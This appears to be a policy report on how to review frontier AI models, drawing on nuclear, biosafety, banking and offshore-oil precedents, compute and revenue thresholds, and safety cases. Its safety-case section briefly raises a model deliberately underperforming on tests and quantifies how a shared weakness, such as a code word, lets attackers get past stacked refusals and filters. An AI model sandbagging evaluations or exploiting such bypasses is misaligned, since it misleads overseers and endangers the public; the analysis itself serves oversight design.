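The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1947 it asked a group of leading scientists, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to assess the dangers of reactors. Teller later compared the group to a traffic cop, unpopular but necessary. In 1953 the commission merged the group with a committee on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee could advise the commission, but the public had no right to see its advice.

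In January 1956 a consortium of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor in Michigan, later named Fermi 1. It would use liquid sodium as a coolant and produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the safeguards committee told the commission privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee also doubted that the consortium could resolve the problem on its proposed schedule.

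The commissioners nevertheless voted three to one to issue a construction permit, on the condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the plant. This compromise was defensible because an unfinished reactor can't melt down. But refusing an operating licence is harder after a company has spent years and a great deal of money on construction.

The dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the warning. When the committee demanded the report, the commission offered it only if members kept it confidential, and the members rejected that condition. The commission also denied the report to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor was to be built. Labour unions challenged the permit but failed to stop construction.

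Staff of the joint committee then studied whether the law should require such reports to be public. The commission argued that publicity would make its advisers less candid. The staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public could read them. Hubert Yount, an executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual, warned that people might decline to serve if their reports could drag them into a public controversy. Insurers wanted the advisory committee to survive because they would have to pay for accidents and had few other independent assessments to rely on.

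Congress gave the committee a legal basis in 1957 as part of the Price-Anderson Act, which also limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Nourbakhsh (2023) attributes the change partly to the Fermi dispute. The act allowed the committee up to 15 members, with four-year terms, and required it to review every application for a commercial power reactor. The committee's report on each application had to be made public, except for classified parts, and the commission had to hold a public hearing. The commissioners still made the decision, but they could no longer hide it when they overruled the committee.

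Fermi 1 was already under construction. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt. The committee had not predicted this accident, but it had complained that too little was known about such reactors, and the accident supports that complaint.

Better evidence for the committee comes from designs that changed after its reviews. In 1959 it objected to an unusual reactor at Piqua, Ohio, and the applicant agreed to a stronger containment system. In 1964 its concerns about the Connecticut Yankee plant led to changes in large reactors to prevent an accident from ejecting a control rod, a device that helps regulate the nuclear reaction. In the 2023 financial year, the committee reported that regulators had fully accepted about 85 per cent of its recommendations and partly accepted the rest. This is the committee's own count,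 and it doesn't separate major redesigns from clearer wording in reports.

Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews took up about 3 to 11 per cent of the total time for licensing new reactors. The committee cost $5.4 million in 2023, mostly for its staff, because the members are part-time experts who may work no more than 130 days a year. These figures exclude the time that applicants and the regulator's staff spend preparing for meetings. Richard Meserve, a co-author of the report, used to chair the regulator, so he is well informed but not a disinterested observer.

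The 1957 law also created unnecessary work. The commission interpreted it as requiring a review of every amendment to a licence, however small. In 1962 Congress made reviews of amendments optional and let the commission decide when to ask for one. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, had argued that the committee should make that choice, because it was meant to be a check on the commission's staff and people would question its effectiveness if the staff could decide what it saw.

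His argument became important again in 2025. The committee had moved intact to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, according to the NRC. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the statute requires. The NRC then exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from the committee's review of their licence renewals, which it could do because only its own regulation required those reviews. The committee must still review new reactors because Congress requires it.

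### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 prominent researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume safely.

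NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which turned the Asilomar report into guidelines. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them in June 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Containment was both physical, with measures such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological, with weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A biosafety committee at each institution oversaw the work, and the national committee dealt with difficult cases.

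There was no equivalent of Tuskegee or the Fermi dispute, and Congress never passed a law extending the guidelines to everyone. At first they bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later applied them to the work they funded. Government lawyers agreed that the president could not extend them to private laboratories by executive order without a basis in statute. The same limit would apply to a president who wanted to require AI developers to get licenses.

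Companies could therefore ignore the guidelines, although many followed them voluntarily. Some local governments didn't want to rely on voluntary compliance, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the guidelines binding on laboratories in the city. Federal officials eventually used older laws to cover some commercial work. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency used its authority under a pesticide law to fine Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian company, for testing modified bacteria on trees on its roof without permission.

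NIH's main sanction is withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines* explains that compliance remains mandatory for every institution that receives NIH funding for this type of research. The loss of funding is a serious threat to a university, but it does not threaten a company that has never applied for a grant.

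The guidelines had the advantage that NIH could change them without waiting for Congress, and it relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 as researchers gained experience. The research has not caused any known epidemic, but it's hard to say how much credit the biosafety committees deserve. Most of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared at Asilomar, so even weak oversight might have looked successful.

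### Banking

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders and can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. They multiply each loan by a risk weight and require capital equal to a percentage of the result. If that percentage is 8 per cent, a €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100 per cent and €3.2 million at a risk weight of 40 per cent.

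The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital rules. The standards become binding only when national authorities adopt them. In the United States, Congress requires capital rules but leaves most of the details to regulators, who often follow the Basel agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The committee's first agreement, in 1988, put loans into a few broad classes. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for one to a company close to bankruptcy, although it could charge the weaker company more interest. Large banks already had their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default. The second agreement, Basel II, published in 2004, let them use such models to calculate their legal capital requirements if a supervisor approved. The committee made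 this change because the old rules were too crude, without a scandal to prompt it.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested how far banks' models agreed by having 32 large banks estimate the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier, but not about how risky those borrowers were. They also estimated how much of a loan they would lose in a default, and for many governments even the middle half of these estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

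To see how much this mattered, the committee assumed that every bank had reported capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced each bank's risk weights with the median for the group. The ratio would have fallen to 7.8 per cent at one bank and risen to 11.8 per cent at another, but 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one percentage point of 10 per cent. The committee cautioned that an outlier was not necessarily wrong. Governments and large companies seldom default, so banks had little data and relied partly on expert judgement.

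AI developers have even less data on catastrophic harm. They might also agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either has crossed the threshold on which a release decision usually depends. A regulator could check for such disagreement by asking several developers to assess the same model.

The committee found similar differences in the models that banks used for trading. In a test with 15 banks, about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors applied to the banks' results, usually without publishing them, according to the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). In December the committee published a larger test with 17 banks. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24 and 30 per cent of the mean. When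 the committee recalculated one common measure of risk using the same assumptions for every bank, such as the length of the data period, the variation fell by about a third.

These exercises could not show whether banks were biasing their estimates in their own favour. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined this in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Two banks might lend to the same company in the same year, but only one bank's estimate of the probability of default would affect its capital requirement. Both were estimating the same probability, so their answers should have been similar on average.

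Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital requirements than where they didn't, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest at banks that had most to gain, such as those with little spare capital. Banks also charged relatively high interest on the loans they had reported as safe, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks' capital requirements for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

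A borrower's estimated risk did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new system, and Behn and colleagues don't claim that bankers simply typed in lower numbers. The models performed worst on loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentives had changed how banks lent and what information they recorded. Supervisors had approved every model, delaying approval until they were satisfied that it was reliable. But some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor could not easily check them all for small biases.

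In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the standard method, which doesn't use the bank's own models. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The European Union began to phase in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. American regulators also impose leverage requirements, which generally depend on a bank's total assets regardless of their risk.

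The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but it doesn't make the model accurate. It also reduces the reward for lending to very safe borrowers. And it works only if the standard method is independent of the bank. The committee had already found that, for one group of complex trades, a floor did little to reduce variation when banks also used their own models to calculate the floor. An equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of tests and safeguards that applied regardless of the developer's own assessment. Someone other than the developer would have to design them.

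### What the law added

Legislators and regulators added different things in each case.

| | Research review boards | Reactor safeguards committee | Biosafety committees | Banks' internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Covers most federally funded research on people, and trials of drugs and devices | Covers every new commercial power reactor | Covers institutions with NIH money for this research | Applies to banks that choose to use models |
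| Outsiders | At least one member | Part-time experts from outside the regulator's staff | At least two members | The supervisor approves the models |
| Records | Minutes and votes | Reports in the licensing record | Minutes | Documentation for the supervisor |
| Public reasons | Not required | Required, except for secrets | Partly, through the minutes | Summary figures about risk |
| Sanctions | Suspension of research or funding | None of its own, but the commission can refuse a licence | Loss of NIH funding | More capital, or loss of approval |

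A statute can create all of these fairly quickly, but it can't make reviewers knowledgeable. The Veterans Affairs boards had the same legal powers and still reached contradictory decisions. A statute also can't guarantee that reviewers will notice an assumption they share with the people under review. An outside member may help, but one outsider on a board of ten colleagues can easily lose the vote or defer to the specialists.

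### Whether a company's own body is a good template

Critics of the template approach argue that a company designs its review body to serve the company. The body examines the dangers that management chooses to track and answers to people who want to sell the product. If a legislature copied it, the state would inherit those choices and give them official approval. The German evidence supports this argument, since supervision did not remove the bias that came from letting a company's own estimate determine its obligations.

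Rules modelled on the largest companies' practices may also favour those companies. Only large German banks could afford the systems that supervisors required for internal models. Behn and colleagues found that these banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the standard method. A small AI developer might likewise struggle to pay for the committees and reports that OpenAI or Google can afford.

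A new regulator rarely has better expertise than the people it regulates. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission's staff knew far less about reactor safety than their successors do, and the safeguards committee gave them access to some of the country's best specialists. NIH had no staff who could judge thousands of experiments in hospitals they had never visited. If officials had waited until they could design their own review process, people would have kept experimenting and building reactors in the meantime.

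A regulator can also become less dependent over time. By 1961 the commission's staff thought they could now handle routine cases and proposed that the committee concentrate on new or significant ones. The staff could learn from the committee because they saw its reasoning and had to respond to it. Officials who receive only a company's final verdict don't get that chance to learn.

The reply is persuasive about tests and technical evidence, where AI developers know things that no government does, but it is a much weaker argument for leaving the decision with the company. The reactor committee's members did not own the reactors they reviewed, and a university's leaders cannot overrule its review board when it rejects a study. A legislature could therefore use the reports that developers already write for their internal reviewers, and the methods behind them, but give the decision to people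 whom the developer neither appoints nor pays.

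## Deciding which models must be reviewed

A state review body cannot examine every AI model, so the law has to specify which ones developers must submit. The legal paper *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that legislators could choose them by test scores, revenue, number of users, intended use or the amount of computation used in training. Current laws and proposals mostly use four triggers: training compute, measured capability, developer size and intended use. Each can miss a dangerous model, so many laws combine two of them.

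### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of basic calculations that computers perform to train a model. Developers can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is there because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two when the model processes the token and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N counts only the active ones.

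Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The result is above 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but less than a fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's SB 53 (State of California, 2025). To reach California's figure in the initial training run alone, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens. California also counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, American bills took their high threshold from an executive order by President Joe Biden.

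Compute is attractive mainly because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This can be before training ends, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidelines. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but must prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

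### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that required 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would require only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2029, far too few to meet California's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" for this reason.

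Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, is another problem because the small model keeps much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. When the European Commission decides whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, it includes the computation used to train the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works well when a company distils its own model, but a company that distils a competitor's may not know how much computation the competitor used.

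A user can also make a model more capable by using more computation at run time, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. If a model breaks into a certain type of network in 2 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which an ability that would need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses a lot of computation at run time. None of the thresholds the paper examined takes run-time computation into account.

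*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time computation in any measure of a model's potential, but users decide how much to use, often long after release. It would be more practical to keep the threshold based on training computation and test models with as much run-time computation as a determined attacker could afford.

Fine-tuning someone else's model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, yet it can remove safeguards or add specialist skills. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, that is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, over 30 times what a typical fine-tuning run needs. The rule exempts thousands of harmless businesses, but also anyone who, with little compute, turned a published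 model into a hacking tool.

### The secret test for a covered frontier model

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), selects models by capability instead of compute. It tells officials to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government early access to the model, but the order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

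A capability test can catch a capable model that was trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether it is covered, and by then the developer may already be using it. A test that measures only hacking ability would also miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because published answers may end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra. The case for hiding the threshold for review is weaker. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, where the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, while classifying its assessment methods. If the threshold were published in the same way, a company could work out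 its obligations without learning how officials would examine its model.

An AI rule could likewise state publicly that it covers any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, while the test networks stay secret. Developers might aim just below a published threshold, but that is harder when the threshold is a capability rather than an amount of compute. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but this mainly helps companies that already have contacts in Washington.

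The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. But officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to a person familiar with the briefing who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

### Open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The White House framework would exempt such models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. A voluntary American scheme would also have had little influence over the Chinese companies that make many of them, including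 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The exemption is still hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or add filters after discovering a danger, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same capability. The exemption may also fail to help the companies it spares. Nolan reports that some in the industry fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

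The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act would make releasing a model's weights one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Both approaches let small open projects continue, but neither treats openness as evidence of safety.

### Revenue and spending

California imposes its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that exceed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting critical incidents. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and legislators raised it to meet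 objections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that other recent state laws use similar definitions.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies costs they can't afford, but it can exempt a company that has raised billions from investors to build a frontier model and hasn't sold anything yet. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have exempted such a company. It would have applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue, and its heavier duties began at $500 million, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*.

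The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) only partly closes this loophole. A later post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, credits the bill with closing it because the basic reporting duties apply to any developer that passes the compute threshold. But the two higher tiers cover only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI development but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and avoid the audits.

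Anthropic's proposal handles this better. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, builds on a framework the company published in June, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that framework, a developer is covered if it trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and meets either a revenue or a spending threshold. The company with $40 million in revenue would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Anthropic had earlier called California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models. The draft may still change, since the company has promised to rewrite its provisions on state law (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

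| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, or designation | No test |
| California, large developers | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
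| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Any size test leaves out small companies with dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in their law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

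### Intended use and the FDA's device classes

Sorting products by intended use works when the maker can predict what customers will do with them. It is the basis of the EU's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The approach fails for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

But intended use can reveal a danger that the other triggers miss. A start-up might train a small model specifically to design proteins or viruses. The model would fall below the compute threshold and the company below the revenue threshold. California's law would not cover the model anyway, because that law applies only to models designed for general use. Biden's order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data: 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of its general figure.

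The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by intended use and risk. Most Class I devices, which are low-risk products such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II contains moderate-risk products such as powered wheelchairs. Their makers usually have to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, normally have to supply clinical evidence and obtain approval.

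A new type of device has no existing device to be equivalent to, so the law puts it in Class III even if it is fairly harmless. In 1997 Congress created an alternative, the De Novo route. The maker submits evidence that ordinary controls can make the device reasonably safe, and the FDA may then place it in Class I or II. Later makers can use that device as their point of comparison, so the FDA doesn't have to assess each new device from scratch.

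The FDA can also move an entire category of devices to a higher risk class. It originally let companies sell surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina as a Class II device, largely because it resembled hernia mesh. In 2008 the agency warned doctors about serious complications. It moved the mesh to Class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it after they failed to show that it was safe and effective enough.

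An AI regulator could use the De Novo method by placing every model above a compute threshold in the highest class until the developer showed that it belonged lower. The EU's rebuttable presumption already works much like this. Substantial equivalence would be riskier to borrow, because two models may have almost the same design and training data, yet only one may be able to carry out a cyberattack. In the mesh case, resemblance misled the regulator even about a physical object, and correcting the mistake took years.

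### Who can change the threshold

A legislature that writes a number into a statute usually has to pass another statute to change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

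The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach. But if training becomes more efficient, the thresholds may need to fall, and only Congress could lower them.

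The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend. The Commission can act sooner on a single dangerous model by designating it, including after an alert from its scientific panel. The NSA director can probably change the American threshold fastest, because it is not in a statute or a published rule, but outsiders might never learn of the change.

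A two-year review is slow for this industry. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released one frontier model and shelved the next. If a regulator could designate individual models for review, with published reasons and a right of appeal, it could respond to a surprise without changing the general threshold. The threshold could then change more slowly, giving developers time to plan.

### Models that only the developer uses

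A duty that begins at release would have come too late for the 2026 incidents during testing and training. California's law also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send state officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Under the framework in Anthropic (2026), public risk reports would also cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers.

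In the EU, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research might not be covered. The White House framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's review. But officials asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, which staff may already have been using for months.

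A single training run produces too many internal versions for the law to sensibly require a full review of each. It could require one before a developer gives a model to staff beyond the testing team or connects it to outside systems. OpenAI's new alignment check comes at a similar point. A review at that point would still miss accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, unless the developer also had to notify the state before training. The developer can calculate the planned training compute at that stage, although nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists.

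## What the developer has to submit

A developer whose model comes under review has to send the regulator a file about it, and the law can require either a compliance file or a safety case. In a compliance file, the developer shows that it followed rules somebody else wrote, for example by running a prescribed test and reporting a score below the limit. In a safety case, the developer has to make its own argument that the model is safe. Google DeepMind's staff write safety cases for the company's internal reviewers.

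For example, a rule may require a firewall on an oil platform to withstand fire for an hour, and the operator can prove this with a test certificate. But if gas explodes beside the wall, it may collapse at once, even though the certificate is accurate. An operator writing a safety case, by contrast, has to consider what could happen near the wall and whether the wall would survive it.

Compliance files take less work to check, and officials can easily compare one company's file with another's. They work well when engineers have learned from past accidents which rules matter. AI regulators don't have that experience, and a test they choose in January may miss an ability that new models have by June. With a safety case, the developer can address a new danger without waiting for a new rule. But the developer also has more room to leave out awkward facts, so the regulator needs staff who can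 spot what is missing. Britain has relied on safety cases for decades in offshore oil and nuclear power, with mixed results.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, the night crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded. The firewalls gave way because they were designed to resist fire, not a blast. The disaster killed 167 people and destroyed the platform, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

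Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* recounts that he found poor training, no procedure for shift handovers, and a permit system that workers often ignored. Permits tell one crew what another is repairing. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, but Cullen considered the inspection too superficial to test its safety. He made 106 recommendations, including compulsory safety cases. He also wanted the HSE to take over enforcement from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production.

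The government accepted the recommendations in full (Hansard, 1996). Under regulations that took effect on 31 May 1993, each operator had to submit a safety case that identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and explained how the operator controlled them and managed safety. It could not run the platform unless the HSE accepted the case. Operators of existing platforms finished the transition in November 1995. Later regulations kept the acceptance requirement, and operators now have to review their cases thoroughly at least every five years.

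The operator remains responsible for safety after the HSE accepts its file, and can't defend itself by citing that acceptance if the platform catches fire. A law on AI would need the same rule, or developers could cite the regulator's acceptance to defend themselves in court.

### How the nuclear regulator examines a case

Anyone who runs a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence and can decide which conditions safety requires, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. One standard condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* notes that most conditions set a goal and let the operator decide how to reach it.

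The operator must show that it has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This means it must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike a fixed rule, this standard becomes stricter as better precautions become available, without anyone having to amend it.

An operator writes the safety case in stages. ONR's *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, explains that an early design may need little more than a statement of principles and intentions, but a working plant needs complete arguments and evidence. Before a hazard exists, the operator has to show how it will control it. The operator also has to identify weak points and uncertainties in the case.

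The ONR can set a hold point, a step that the operator may not take without permission. At Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, the company needed this permission before it could pour concrete for the buildings around the first reactor. ONR specialists sampled the company's documents and wrote a report for each discipline. They concluded that the design was good enough for that stage and that the company was managing the remaining risks, so they recommended consent without certifying the finished plant.

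Once a plant is running, the safety case determines how staff operate it. If the engineers' calculations hold only below a certain temperature, that temperature becomes an operating limit, and the maintenance schedule has to include the equipment that enforces it. The operator must update the case after modifying the plant and normally reviews all of it every ten years.

An AI regulator could set hold points before a large training run, before employees get access to the model, and before release. A ten-year review would be of little use, since few models stay on sale that long. Approval in stages also has a disadvantage seen at the Fermi 1 reactor, where each consent made a later refusal more expensive.

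### Claims, arguments and evidence

The ONR expects a reader to be able to follow a safety case from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that the operator must show to be true, such as "the fuel stays intact during normal operation". The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. The evidence may include calculations, test results and records from similar plants.

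Suppose a developer claims that its new model, even without safeguards, cannot give someone with basic biology training serious help with a mass-casualty attack. "Serious" needs a definition, such as a substantially better chance of success than the person would have with a search engine and textbooks. The developer could divide the main claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What could be wrong |
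|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the help an attacker would need | Experts divided an attack into stages and matched a test to each | The list of stages and the experts' reasons | The experts may have overlooked a kind of help |
| The model performed below the danger level | Staff set the level before they saw any results | A dated test plan, all results, and a trial with volunteers | Written tests may not measure practical help |
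| The tests revealed the model's full ability | Testers used a version that rarely refuses, gave it tools and let it try repeatedly | Records of every method they tried | The model may have underperformed deliberately, or attackers may find better methods |
| The results apply to the model on sale | The developer tested the version it will release and will retest after major changes | A digital fingerprint of the model file and a log of changes | Customers may add tools or train the model further |

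In the volunteer trial, the developer would give one group the model and the other only ordinary sources, then compare their performance on harmless laboratory tasks. A small trial could easily miss a real effect. If 5 per cent of people succeeded without the model and 10 per cent with it, a trial with 50 people in each group would probably find no statistically significant difference, even though the model had doubled the success rate. The regulator should therefore ask how small an effect the trial could have detected.

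The main claim is also less certain than any of the four claims that support it. If a reviewer were 95 per cent confident in each of the four, and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all four were true would be 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81 per cent. That would leave about a one-in-five chance that the safety case's conclusion doesn't follow.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that depend on a model's capabilities from claims that hold only under specific constraints. The biological example is of the first type. The developer can no longer make that claim once the model is good enough to help an attacker, and then has to argue that the model is safe as long as certain safeguards work.

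Joshua Clymer and colleagues worked out such an argument in 2025. In their example, the developer pays experts to get past the safeguards and records how much effort this takes. It uses the result to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and it keeps testing after release in case someone discovers an easier method. The estimate depends on assumptions about the number and persistence of attackers, which laboratory tests cannot verify.

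*A Structured Approach* also lists comparative arguments, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it is similar to another one. They are convenient for a company whose competitor already sells something comparable. But if every developer argues that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total risk can grow a great deal without anyone having to justify the increase. The "substantial equivalence" rule for medical devices has the same weakness.

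### Why shared weaknesses matter

A developer that relies on safeguards will usually have several. Suppose the model refuses dangerous requests and a separate filter checks its answers. Each fails on 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

of requests. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a code word that neither recognises. That cause defeats both safeguards on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of requests. The other failures, 0.009 for each safeguard, remain independent, so the total is

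0.001 + 0.009<sup>2</sup> = 0.001081, or about 0.11 per cent.

The shared cause makes a joint failure about 11 times as likely. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would lower the joint failure rate only to about 0.10 per cent.

The difference matters most when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of getting through at least once when the safeguards are independent. With the common cause, the chance is about 66 per cent. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from failed attempts and share methods that work.

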